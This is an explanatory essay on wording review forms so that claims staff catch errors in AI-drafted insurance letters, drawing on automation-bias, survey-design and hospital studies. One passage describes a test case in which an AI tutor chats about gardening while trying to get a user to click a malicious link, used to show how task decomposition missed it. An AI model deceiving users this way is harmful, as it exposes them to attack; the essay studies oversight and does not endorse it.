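The paper gives conflicting results for reliance. One passage reports a significant improvement, meaning that people became more likely to follow the AI when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. A later passage reports "reduced reliance calibration but improved decision-making accuracy", though the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.302). The paper is also inconsistent about trust. The text describes a significant fall among people who answered the questions, but the results table lists that figure under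 people who saw a chart of past performance. These results are too unreliable to show that reflective questions improve reliance, and with 18 people in the group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

The participants' comments are more useful than the statistics. One found the AI unreliable because it "kept saying that there was pizza on the plate" when there was none. Another noticed the same kind of mistake and wanted to pick the other meal. A question that repeats the AI's claim about a case gives the reviewer something specific to check against the facts. On a claim letter, "Is the excess of €300 stated in the policy?" gives the reviewer a figure to look up, unlike "Is the amount correct?"

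### Telling reviewers how accurate the output is likely to be

Reviewers may catch more errors if they get information instead of questions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score with a green, amber or red light. The researchers derived this score from the ratings of three language models of different families.

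Reviewers who did not know which physicians had seen the cues then scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This benefit is clearer than any the questions produced, and the participants were trained professionals working with a recent model. However, the interval is wide, and the score measures the quality of reasoning across all six cases, not how often physicians caught the AI's errors.

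It also doesn't show how the physicians used the light. Some may have examined a case more closely when they saw red. Others may have discounted anything with a red light, which would raise their scores as long as the light was right. Those physicians would be relying on the three models to detect errors. They would pass the test for evaluation on cases where the light was right, but would miss errors that it didn't flag.

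Participants in the heart-sound experiment also received an accuracy figure, but it was misleading because it described the AI's past performance and stayed at 96% while the AI failed. An insurer that tells reviewers its system is right 95% of the time gives them an accurate average but doesn't help them find the six faulty letters. A warning about a particular letter could direct their attention, provided its source doesn't miss the same errors as the AI.

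### Which kinds of question changed behaviour

The most promising questions concern a particular claim or step in the output and are hard to answer without going back to the source. The assumptions question did better than the what-if question, and what people said and did in the interviews and the meal experiment also supports questions of this kind. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody has clearly shown that such a question works better than no extra question. Questions about the reviewer's own trust or confidence changed very little. Asking people to judge first made them form their own view, but many abandoned it when the AI disagreed.

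Conditions in these experiments also favored careful review more than those in a claims department do. Ghosh and colleagues planted faults in three out of five outputs and offered a bonus for good feedback, and their participants finished in about an hour. In the trial with the traffic lights, half the recommendations were wrong. People who see errors that often soon learn that checking is worthwhile, but serious errors are rare at the insurer. A good question could have considerably less effect by a reviewer's hundredth letter of the day.

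None of these studies directly tested structured attestation, which would mean comparing a signed, compulsory form with plain approval of AI output. The insurer could make that comparison by adding a third group, with only an approve button, to its trial of the five boxes with and without a signature. The test would need to last for weeks, because the main worry about such forms is how reviewers use them once they know them by heart.

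## Choosing questions the reviewer is able to answer

A question that sends reviewers back to the source helps only if the source contains the answer. Suppose a reviewer at the insurer opens a claim file to check a payment and finds that nobody has uploaded the repair invoice. Even a careful reviewer must then either tick "the amount is correct" without knowing whether it is, or leave the box empty, which sends back a letter that may be sound.

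### Answers with nothing behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers were often barely related. He concluded that many of them had no opinion on those issues and had answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and even well-informed people give them on questions they have never considered.

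Someone who satisfices could have given a better answer by working harder, but someone with no opinion has no better answer to find. The reviewer without an invoice is more like the person with no opinion, although a correct amount exists and a colleague with the invoice could work it out.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply Converse's idea to the ratings of AI output that developers use to train language models. They sort these ratings into four types, most of which have a counterpart on the insurer's form:

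| Type of response | Example from the ratings | On the insurer's form |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference | One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 | Ticking "the amount is correct" with no invoice in the file |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person | Judging tone by its warmth one day and its brevity the next |
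| Measurement artefact: the rating process went wrong | A reply that merely repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | Misreading a box |
| Genuine preference: the rater holds a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Agreement with a political statement got 63 and 85 | Objecting whenever a letter accuses a customer of lying |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose telling the types apart by checking whether a rater gives similar scores to the same item at different times, to the same content in different words, to items in a different order, and to different items that involve the same value. They ran the first two checks on existing data. In one dataset, they found 44 cases in which a rater gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart, and they classed 25 of these as non-attitudes. In another, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. When two requests meant the same thing,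 the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

Removing the most inconsistent raters from the second dataset changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the raters also scored requests 13 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistent ones were making the verdicts more lenient. But this doesn't show that the consistent raters were right, since someone who scores every request 100 is perfectly consistent. Removing raters at random would also overturn some close majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve models trained on the ratings.

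The 18.6% is not an estimate of how often factual reviews go wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues look for consistency because no record can settle how harmful a request is. The insurer can compare a reviewer's answer about an amount with the file. Relying on consistency would mislead it, because a reviewer who ticks every box on every letter passes all four checks, as does one who always takes "correct" to mean "matches the invoice" and never deducts the excess. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that raters can consistently misunderstand the criteria, and suggest interviewing them about how they interpret them. In factual review too, some answers contain no information however hard people try, and the remedy is to change the question.

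### What happens when people have to answer

Survey software can withhold the next page until a person has answered every question on the current one, much as the insurer's software holds back a letter. Researchers call this forced answering. Stieger, Reips and Voracek (2007), in *Forced-response in online surveys*, found that it substantially increased the number of people who abandoned a questionnaire. Sischka, Décieux and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Forced Answering and Reactance on Answering Behavior*, also found that more people quit, and that answers to open questions were shorter. They traced these effects to people's resentment at losing the freedom to skip questions. Several other studies found no effect on how many people quit.

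An employee can't abandon the form so easily, so it matters more what people write when they stay. Décieux, Mergener and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation of the forced answering option within online surveys*, gave 625 German students a questionnaire of about 100 items on relationships and sex. One group could skip questions, another had to answer them all, and a third had to answer but could choose "prefer not to answer":

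| | Free to skip | Had to answer | Had to answer, with an opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to skip a question | 36.1% | 39.0% | 16.9% |
| Admitted to dishonest answers | 20.7% | 24.3% | 13.0% |
| Failed an attention check | 12.5% | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| Average number of items without a real answer | 1.28 | 0 | 1.71 |

Students who were required to answer every question did so, but nearly a quarter of them admitted that some of their answers were dishonest. Among students given an opt-out, that share was about half as large, and they skipped fewer than two questions per person. The gap between the first two groups is small enough to be chance, so the study is stronger evidence for offering an opt-out than against compulsion. The students who did not answer knew the answers and wanted to keep them private, whereas the reviewer without an invoice does not know the answer and has nothing to hide.

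A better comparison is an experiment in which people may not have known what they thought. Elkjær and Wlezien, in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked 4,810 American adults whether they supported eight policies. Everyone could skip a question, but only half saw a "don't know" option. Those without it skipped 10 questions out of 19,240. Those with it gave no opinion 2,868 times, which is 15% of the time overall and 38.5% on the estate tax. One person who had chosen "don't know" on that tax later got the same question without the option, and wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

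Some people who weren't offered a "don't know" option seem to have guessed. Among those who knew least about politics, opinion on the estate tax split almost evenly without the option, but when it was available, only 39% of those who gave a view wanted to keep the tax. Guessing would produce this pattern because it pulls the result towards an even split. The same pattern appeared on some other issues but not on all eight, and the average shift across all respondents was about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

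### The case against an opt-out

Krosnick objects that a no-opinion option also attracts people who could have answered. Krosnick and colleagues examined nine experiments in three household surveys and found that people with the least education chose such options most often. They concluded that the option discourages people from working out what they think, so researchers get fewer answers without improving their quality. Many survey organisations stopped offering it as a result.

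Elkjær and Wlezien also found some support for this. Even people who knew a lot about politics chose "don't know" about 10% of the time when it was offered, and the balance of opinion among the rest hardly changed. We would expect this if well-informed people were using the option to save effort. An opt-out therefore seems to serve both people who can't answer and people who would rather not, and in an opinion survey it is very hard to tell them apart.

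When a claims reviewer answers "could not check," the insurer can find out whether that is true, because a supervisor can open the file and look for the invoice. Survey researchers have no such way to check whether a respondent has an opinion on the estate tax.

This makes the option much safer in review than in opinion research. Leaving it out is also more dangerous in review because, unlike a respondent pressed for an opinion, a reviewer without the invoice has nothing to base an answer on.

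### Keeping "could not check" from becoming the easy exit

People almost never skipped a question when they were only allowed to, so the insurer should print "could not check" next to each question. It also needs to follow up when a reviewer chooses that option. Décieux and colleagues describe a study by de Leeuw and colleagues in which explicitly offering "prefer not to answer" increased missing data and often made the remaining answers less reliable. Letting people skip and then politely prompting them worked better. Décieux and colleagues also describe a study in which a prompt straight after the skipped question recovered far more answers than a reminder at the end.

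The insurer could combine these findings. A reviewer who chooses "could not check" would immediately see a short list of reasons, such as "invoice missing", "policy wording missing" or "documents disagree", and would name the document concerned. Nobody has tested this combination on people reviewing AI output, but it is harder to misuse than a bare opt-out, because a reviewer who hasn't opened the file doesn't know which document is missing, and a false reason is easy to disprove.

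When a reviewer answers "could not check", the letter should stay on hold and go to someone who can obtain the document. If that answer released the letter, reviewers could clear the queue faster by choosing it than by checking. Counting it as an error found would inflate both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate with letters that nobody had judged. The insurer should count these answers separately and have a supervisor open a sample of the files. If the invoice is usually there, the reviewer is using the option to avoid work. If it is usually missing, the insurer has a filing problem that a mandatory tick would have hidden.

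### Breaking a judgement into smaller questions

Sometimes the reviewer has the evidence but the question covers too much. "The amount is correct" combines several look-ups, a calculation and a comparison in a single tick. Decomposition splits such a judgement into narrow questions that the reviewer answers from the source document, without seeing the AI's answer:

1. What is the total on the repair invoice?
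2. What excess does the policy schedule show?
3. What is the policy limit for this kind of loss?

For the letter that wrongly offers €2,400, the reviewer would enter €2,400, the €300 excess and a limit of, say, €10,000. Software would calculate €2,100 and hold the letter back because the amounts differ. The reviewer isn't given a statement to agree with, and has to find the excess to fill it in. Because the software makes the comparison, the reviewer also doesn't have to stand by a judgement when the AI disagrees, which participants in the heart-sound experiment struggled to do.

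There is good reason to hide the AI's answer during the look-up. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two answers that GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, rated most likely. On questions the AI had answered correctly, people were 17 percentage points more accurate than when working alone. On questions it had answered wrongly, they gained only 5 points, which could have been due to chance, and they still adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time.

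The same study also tried decomposition. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and passed those it was unsure of to people. It then combined all the answers into a final one. The researchers compared the results on 122 questions that the AI had found especially uncertain, counting the majority answer wherever several people had responded:

| Kind of question | Questions | Right: people alone | Right: with subtasks | Right: AI alone |
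|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up online | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Comprehension of long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 (35.2%) | 36 (29.5%) | 46 (37.7%) |

Overall, decomposition produced worse results than letting people answer the question on their own. Scores did improve on the comprehension questions, but almost entirely because of the AI, since people received only 0.5% of the subtasks and the AI scored just as well without them. The look-up questions are a fairer test, because people handled nearly half the subtasks and could search for each fact separately, but the improvement there was only two questions out of 20.

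In one failure, from the deception cases, an AI tutor chatted about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None of them concerned whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so nobody considered that question. Other failures came on science questions where the AI answered every subtask with high confidence, passed none to people, and got the combined answer wrong.

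This was not a clean test of answering without the AI's help, because Xu and colleagues describe a screen that displayed the AI's proposed answer to each subtask, although elsewhere they say participants worked without seeing the model's answers. The AI also chose the subtasks, decided which ones people should answer and wrote the final response. At the insurer, a person who knows how claim letters go wrong should write the questions once, and the rule for combining the answers should be simple arithmetic where possible. This approach works for amounts, where each figure comes from a known document and the figures fully determine the result, but not for a dispute over whether damage was "gradual" or "sudden", where the reviewer has to weigh the evidence as a whole.

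### Screening each question

Before a question goes on the form, its designer can put it through three steps:

1. **Name the evidence.** Write down which document settles the question and where in that document to look. Then describe one fault that would change the answer. If nobody can do this, rewrite the question or drop it.
2. **Confirm that reviewers have it.** Take 20 recent files and see whether the document is there, whether an ordinary reviewer's account can open it and whether the reviewer has the training to interpret it.
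3. **Time the check.** Have several reviewers carry it out on those files and record how long it takes, including the time spent finding the document. Xu and colleagues noticed that on tedious questions people tended to use the AI's suggestion as a shortcut instead of verifying it, so a slow check is a warning sign even when the evidence is available.

Here is how the insurer's five boxes might fare, with invented times:

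| Box | What settles it | Does the reviewer have it? | Time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The facts match the file | Claim form and reports, once somebody lists the facts | Yes | 60 seconds for three facts | Name the facts |
| The letter applies the policy clause correctly | Policy wording and the cause of the loss | Yes, but interpreting it takes training | 120 seconds | Split |
| The amount is correct | Invoice, excess and limit | Usually | 90 seconds | Replace with figures to enter |
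| The tone is suitable | The letter and the house style guide | Yes | 20 seconds | Narrow |
| The letter is safe to send | Nothing that anyone can name | No | No clear end | Remove |

"The facts" could refer to anything in a 60-page file, so the insurer should pick the ones that matter most, perhaps the date, the cause of the damage and the item insured. The reviewer can enter these from the claim form, as they do the amounts.

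Any reviewer can enter the number of the policy clause that the letter relies on and confirm that the clause appears in this customer's version of the policy. But deciding whether the clause covers what happened takes judgement, so the insurer should give that question to an experienced handler, at least when the letter refuses a claim.

Tone is also a matter of judgement, so the consistency checks that Ghafouri and colleagues propose would be useful. The insurer could show reviewers the same letter twice, some weeks apart. If their verdicts on its tone often change, the insurer should replace the tone box with points they can check in the text, such as whether the letter explains how to appeal.

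Even without "safe to send", the checks take 290 seconds, but reviewers have only 240 seconds to read each letter and complete them. Rewording the questions won't make the checks fit in that time. The insurer has to cut questions, divide them among several people or assign each reviewer fewer letters.

"Safe to send" fails at the first step because reviewers can't check it against any document. One reviewer may take it to mean that the letter contains no errors, another that the customer won't complain, and a third that the company won't end up in court. Reviewers also can't find out some of the relevant facts, such as whether another department wrote to the same customer yesterday. A reviewer who has ticked the other four boxes has little reason to leave this one empty, so the fifth tick adds little information.

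The best argument for keeping the "safe to send" box is that a list of narrow questions misses any fault its designer didn't foresee, as the gardening case shows. A reviewer might notice that a letter about a house fire is addressed to someone who died in it, and none of the other four boxes clearly covers that. But a tick in the "safe to send" box doesn't show that anyone looked for such faults. An optional field for other problems would let reviewers report what they notice without having to vouch that nothing else is wrong. The insurer could also have an experienced handler read a few whole letters each week without a form, and add a question whenever a new kind of fault turns up. The manager who approved the list would then decide whether passing the listed checks makes a letter safe to send.

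## Wording the questions and setting out the answers

Even when reviewers can find the answer to a question, its wording may let them answer out of habit. A response set is a habit of answering regardless of what the question asks, such as agreeing with every statement or giving the same answer all the way down a page. A reviewer who does either on the insurer's form will release the letter.

### Asking people to agree

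*Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) refers to more than a hundred studies that found acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with any statement. It describes three explanations, each with some support. Some people agree to be polite. Some assume that the researcher believes the statement and is better informed, so they defer. Others satisfice, settling for an answer that seems good enough. Because people tend to look for evidence that a statement is true before evidence against it, those who stop early tend to agree.

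"I confirm that the amount is correct" is the same kind of question. The reviewer's employer wrote the statement and wants the letter sent, so a polite or deferential reviewer is more likely to tick the box. A reviewer who looks only for a matching figure will also find one, because the €2,400 in the letter is on the invoice. The box has no "disagree" option, and when a reviewer leaves it empty, the person who redrafts the letter can't tell whether the amount was too high or too low.

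The alternative to an agree-disagree question is what survey researchers call an item-specific question, whose answers name the possible states. Researchers ask people whether their health is excellent, very good, good, fair or bad, instead of whether they agree that it is excellent. People then have no statement to agree with, and they don't have to convert a judgement about their health into a degree of agreement.

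Saris and colleagues compared the two kinds of question in the European Social Survey, which interviews samples of the public across Europe. In one experiment, people in 14 countries said how often doctors do certain things, from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". About an hour later, they said how far they agreed that doctors "usually" do these things or, in another random group, that doctors "rarely" do them. The researchers then estimated the quality of each question, meaning the share of the variation in answers that reflects people's actual opinions and not random error or the answer format:

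| Topic | Answers name the frequency | Agree or disagree with "usually" | Agree or disagree with "rarely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctors treat patients as equals | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Doctors discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Doctors keep the whole truth from patients | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

Naming the frequencies roughly doubled the quality for two of the topics but not for the last. Saris and colleagues think people couldn't answer that last question well in any form because they don't know what their doctors leave out. Similarly, better wording wouldn't help a reviewer who has no invoice.

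A second experiment, on people's jobs, found a smaller advantage. Average quality was between 0.58 and 0.64 when people rated statements as true or untrue, and between 0.76 and 0.82 when they chose item-specific answers, which named the possible states. Almost all of that gap came from random error. Acquiescence should appear as an effect of the format, so it can't be the whole explanation. Earlier comparisons had mixed results, and the quality figures come from a statistical model of how people's answers correlate, not from checking the answers against the truth. The American National Election Study has nevertheless adopted item-specific answers, as Lelkes and Weiss (2015) note in *Much ado about acquiescence*.

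### Confirming a detail or typing it

A hospital trial comes closer to the insurer's choice between a tick box and a field to fill in. People who order medicines and tests by computer sometimes have the wrong patient's record open. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) randomly divided 4,028 of these people into three groups and examined 901,776 ordering sessions. The control group ordered as usual. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a second group saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to verify them, while the third had an order screen that stayed locked until they typed in the patient's initials, gender and age.

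Clicking to confirm a detail reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, and typing the detail reduced them by 40%. The 95% confidence intervals, 2% to 28% and 29% to 50%, do not overlap. This is the best evidence that reviewers will notice more if they have to produce a detail than if they have to confirm it.

The trial has two weaknesses as a guide for the insurer. Adelman and colleagues counted orders that somebody withdrew and soon placed again for a different patient, so they missed every error that nobody noticed. When they investigated 223 such events, 76% were real wrong-patient orders. Typing also slowed people down by 6.6 seconds per session, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016), so part of the benefit may have come from the pause.

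Another hospital study suggests that a pause does help. *Intercepting wrong-patient orders in a computerized provider order entry system* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) tested a verification box that people could not close for 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, though the study compared periods before and after the change and had no randomized control group. Each box took only seconds, but the boxes appeared so often that they took up 1.5 hours of physicians' time for every error prevented.

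For the insurer, 6.6 seconds on each of 120 letters would add up to 13 minutes a day. That covers only typing details the person already has at hand, and finding an invoice takes longer.

### One list to tick or a separate answer for each item

The insurer could also reverse its form, listing possible faults and asking the reviewer to tick any that the letter contains. An empty box would be ambiguous, because the reviewer might have found no fault, been undecided or overlooked the item. Requiring a yes or no answer for each fault would remove most of this ambiguity.

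People also give different answers in the two formats. *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (Smyth, Dillman and colleagues, 2006) reports 16 comparisons from surveys of students at Washington State University. Students ticked an average of 4.1 options per question from a list, and said yes to 5.0 when they had to answer yes or no to each. Fifteen of the 16 differences were statistically significant. In the online surveys, answering each option separately took two and a half times as long on average. For example, given 12 descriptions of the campus, students ticked 4.4 in 12 seconds or said yes to 6.6 in 36 seconds.

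Smyth and colleagues think that people who have to answer every item consider each one more deeply, whereas people given a list tick a few options that fit and move on. In support, they found that students who spent longer than average on a list ticked 5.6 options, while quicker students ticked 3.7. But the slower students may have taken longer because they had more to report.

The rival explanation is that people say yes out of acquiescence. Smyth and colleagues tested this by adding "don't know" or "neutral" to two of the yes/no questions. If undecided students had been saying yes to be agreeable, the new option should have drawn answers away from yes, but it didn't.

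A British experiment with a sample of the general public gave less support to the idea that yes-or-no questions make people think more deeply. In *Revisiting "yes/no" versus "check all that apply"*, Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues (2015) asked people which of eight measures would reduce poverty. On average, 61% said yes to a measure when they had to answer each one separately, and 36% ticked it on a list. People who spent longer than average on the list still chose only 3.7 measures, compared with 5.3 for people who answered yes or no. If people chose fewer measures from the list only because they thought less, the slower ones should have chosen about as many as the yes-or-no group.

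Nicolaas and colleagues then interviewed 37 people about how they had answered survey questions. On the poverty questions, almost all the answers people had given without much thought were yes. One man said, "I just answered that, with no thought in my head". People who had thought about a measure and were undecided also tended to say yes.

Pew Research Center's *When Online Survey Respondents Only 'Select Some That Apply'* tried to settle the dispute by asking 4,581 American adults about unwelcome events, which people have little reason to claim falsely. Separate questions still produced more reports than a list, by an average of 8 percentage points. For example, 63% said that they or a family member had lost a job and struggled to find another, compared with 51% who ticked this on the list. Pew concluded that the separate questions were more accurate and now uses them whenever possible.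 But it had no records to check the answers against, and it had also changed the labels from a plain yes and no to "Yes, has happened to me" and "No, has not happened to me".

Callegaro, Murakami and colleagues (2015), in *Yes–no answers versus check-all in self-administered modes*, reviewed the experiments and found that people endorsed 1.42 times as many options when they answered yes or no to each one as when they checked all that applied. They suggest that deeper thought and acquiescence may both contribute, and report that the few studies with a way to verify the answers were inconclusive.

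The insurer therefore can't assume that extra yeses are correct. Acquiescence will add false alarms if "yes" means the letter has a fault, and missed errors if "yes" means the letter is sound. It is safer to ask about each item separately, with answers that describe the letter, such as "explains how to appeal" and "does not explain how to appeal". This takes reviewers longer, but neither answer is simply agreement.

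### Grids and the order of options

*Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* (van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne, 2013) reports that some people who give the same answer to every item on a paper questionnaire draw one large circle around that answer for all the items instead of marking each one. Reviewers can do much the same with five tick boxes in a column.

Splitting up the block may help a little. *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items* reports that yes/no questions brought no gain over a tick list when they were in a grid, but some gain when each was asked separately. In Kern and colleagues' experiment, people who labelled tweets on separate screens also applied more labels. However, neither study measured whether people had checked anything, and a reviewer can click "correct" on five screens almost as easily as on one.

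A stronger remedy is to ask questions that can't share an answer. If one field needs a date, another an amount and another the edition of a policy, no single response fits them all. This mainly makes more work for the form's designer. Saris and colleagues point out that agree/disagree scales are popular because one scale suits every question, whereas item-specific answers have to be written for each question.

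People can strongly favour the options near the top of a list. When Pew varied the order of a list of personal traits, 57% of people ticked whichever trait came first and 42% whichever came last. The effect disappeared with yes/no answers. Smyth and colleagues found that students who spent no more than the average time on a list favoured its first three options over its last three in eight out of ten questions.

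Other results were weaker. In Pew's questions about unwelcome events, the order effect was about the same for tick lists and yes/no questions, at 2 to 7 points. Across 21 earlier Pew surveys, it averaged 3 points for tick lists and zero for yes/no questions, although these surveys covered different topics. Nicolaas and colleagues found that people who rushed through a list were no more likely than slower people to choose only from its top half.

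The order of options matters when reviewers pick from a list, such as a list of causes of damage. If the insurer shuffled the list for each letter, the same cause wouldn't always benefit from its position, but reviewers would still choose hastily and would lose time looking for options that had moved. With only four or five causes, the insurer could reasonably keep a fixed order and put the most common cause last, so that position and habit don't both favour it.

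### Reversed items

Some questionnaires mix statements with opposite meanings. A patient who agrees with both "I feel tired" and "I feel fit" has probably not read them carefully. At the insurer, one of the boxes could read "the amount is wrong", so a reviewer who ticked every box would contradict themselves.

Van Sonderen and colleagues examined whether reversing items improves the answers, using a 20-item fatigue questionnaire that 700 Dutch patients with bowel disease had completed. Half the items asked about tiredness and half about fitness. If reversing items made people more attentive, answers to opposite statements about the same thing should have agreed especially well, but they agreed no better than answers to similar statements that pointed the same way. On average, about 5% of patients gave strongly conflicting answers to either kind of pair. For "I feel very active" and "I get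 little done", almost 10% did.

One paper argues that reversing some of a questionnaire's statements can't correct acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. If someone agrees both with a statement that they are tired and with its reverse, they are still just as prone to agree, and the researcher still doesn't know how tired they are. The contradiction doesn't prove acquiescence either, because the person may have overlooked the reversal or misunderstood it.

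*Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines on designing psychological scales, is less negative about reversed items. It accepts that they can control acquiescence but advises using them sparingly, and warns that adding "not" to a statement is especially confusing. How confusing reversed items are depends on the reader. *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* cites a study in which up to 53% of American pupils in grades 3 to 5 (roughly ages eight to eleven) misunderstood negatively worded items. Trained claims staff should do far better, but they would meet the reversed box 120 times a day. If they misread it on only 5% of letters, they would return about six sound letters a day by mistake, as many as there are faulty ones.

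A reversed box would also soon stop exposing careless reviewers. If "the amount is wrong" is always third, reviewers will learn to tick every box except the third. Moving it around would prevent this but would cause more honest mistakes. The insurer would do better to leave out reversed boxes and find careless reviewers by planting known errors in the queue.

### When reviewers know the form by heart

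Most survey respondents see a question once. Airline pilots are more like the insurer's reviewers, because on short routes they may go through the same checklists three to ten times a day. Degani and Wiener (1991) studied cockpit checklists for NASA, and nearly all the pilots they interviewed agreed that the procedure often becomes automatic. One pilot reads out an item and another replies from memory without taking in what the instrument shows. Many pilots recalled looking at a control in the wrong position and seeing it in the right one, because that was where it had always been.

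Degani and Wiener recommend replacing replies such as "set" and "checked" with the actual value wherever possible. One pilot answered "checked and set" while the airspeed markers were still set for landing, and noticed the mistake only during the take-off roll. Having to read out the speeds might have revealed it earlier.

But people can also come to state a value automatically. In 1988, Delta Air Lines flight 1141 crashed after its crew tried to take off without extending the flaps, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. On the cockpit recording, one pilot calls "flaps" and, less than a second later, another gives the expected reply, which includes the flap setting of 15. The crew had evidently said the number so often that they could say it without looking.

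This affects which fields the insurer chooses. The invoice total differs from letter to letter, so reviewers can't enter it from memory. But if nine customers in ten have an excess of €300, reviewers will start typing 300 without opening the policy. The form will still catch a letter that deducts no excess, because the software will subtract the €300, but it will miss one that deducts €300 when the customer's excess is €500.

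Reviewers may also copy a value from somewhere easier to reach than the source. Many hospitals have staff scan the barcode on a patient's wristband. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) warns that people can satisfy the system by scanning a copy of the wristband away from the bedside. The insurer's reviewers could copy the amount from the AI's letter in the same way. Hiding the letter until they have entered their figures would prevent this.

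Rotating the questions is another way to break the routine. Srinivasan and Thomason provide some indirect support for this, as they found that people benefited less from a reason to doubt the AI when every answer came with one. But a question that appears on one letter in four can expose at most a quarter of the errors it is meant to find, unless reviewers check for those errors unprompted. Rotation also doesn't fix a question that reviewers can answer by agreeing. The insurer should ask about the amount on every letter and rotate only the checks it would otherwise have to drop for lack of time.

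A check can remain useful after people have seen it many times. In Green and colleagues' hospital, wrong-patient orders were still 25% below their original rate two years after the verification box was introduced, according to The Hospitalist. The initial reduction was only slightly larger, at 30%. However, people couldn't dismiss the box instantly, and they may have seen it less often than reviewers would see a form that comes with every letter.

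### The insurer's form, rewritten

On the new form, reviewers first answer questions from the claim file while the AI's letter is hidden, then see the letter and answer questions about its text.

| Old box | New question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The facts match the file | On what date did the damage happen, according to the claim form? | A date |
| | What caused the damage, according to the claim form? | One cause from a short list, or "other" with a description |
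| | Which insured item was damaged? | The item's name |
| The letter applies the policy clause correctly | Which edition of the policy does this customer's schedule name? | The edition number |
| | For an experienced handler, if the claim turns on it: was the damage sudden or gradual? | "Sudden", "gradual" or "the evidence does not settle it" |
| The amount is correct | Enter the total shown on the repair invoice | An amount |
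| | Enter the excess shown in the policy schedule | An amount |
| | Enter the policy limit for this kind of loss | An amount |
| The tone is suitable | Which paragraph tells the customer how to appeal? | A paragraph number, or "none" |
| | How does the letter treat the customer? | "Accuses", "is cold", "is neutral" or "is sympathetic" |
| The letter is safe to send | No replacement | |
| | Describe anything else that is wrong (optional) | Free text |

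Each question that depends on a document also has a "could not check" answer, which holds the letter back.

The form has no statements for the reviewer to confirm. Software calculates the payment from the three amounts and compares it with the letter's offer. It can also use the policy edition to check whether the clause in the letter exists in this customer's version. The experienced handler decides how the damage happened before seeing whether the AI paid or refused the claim.

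The software has to take the amount and the clause from the finished letter. If it took them from the data the AI used to write the letter, the form would not show any mistakes the AI made while writing.

Typing will create some false alarms. Reviewers type five dates, amounts and edition numbers for each letter, so if they get one entry in a hundred wrong, about six of the 120 letters a day will contain a slip. When an entry disagrees with the letter, the software should ask the reviewer to read the document again without revealing the AI's figure. Otherwise many reviewers will change their answer to match it.

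The questions about the letter's text are the weakest. If the AI always explains appeals in the last paragraph, reviewers will learn that paragraph's number and can enter it without reading the letter. They could also come to select "is neutral" as automatically as they ticked the old box. The insurer could have software check for the appeal paragraph, and ask a reviewer about the tone only when the letter refuses a claim or mentions fraud.

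The rewritten form is based on this evidence but has not been tested. The survey experiments mostly concern opinions and personal experiences, and the hospital trial concerns patients' identities. If the form works as predicted, reviewers should catch many more wrong amounts than they did with the old boxes, and perhaps slightly more problems of tone. They may catch fewer faults that no question mentions, because filling in fields leaves less time to read the whole letter.

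## What each answer costs the reviewer

Even a well-worded question can get a poor answer if one answer makes more work than the other. On the insurer's old form, ticking a box takes a second. Suppose that a reviewer who leaves a box empty has to file a report that describes the fault, gives the right figure and names the document that proves it. A reviewer who half suspects that an amount is wrong can then tick the box and move on, or spend several minutes on a report that may be unnecessary.

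Survey researchers call it motivated misreporting when people choose an answer to avoid further questions. Eckman classes it as a form of satisficing in *Motivated Misreporting*, an overview of more than a decade of research. The answer that saves work is usually "no" in surveys, but it is "correct" on the insurer's form.

### How people learn to say no

Many surveys use filter questions to determine whether a person gets further questions on a topic. *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (Bach, Eckman and Daikeler, 2020) gives the example "Have you ever held a full-time job?" Anyone who says yes has to give the dates, weekly hours and industry of their most recent one.

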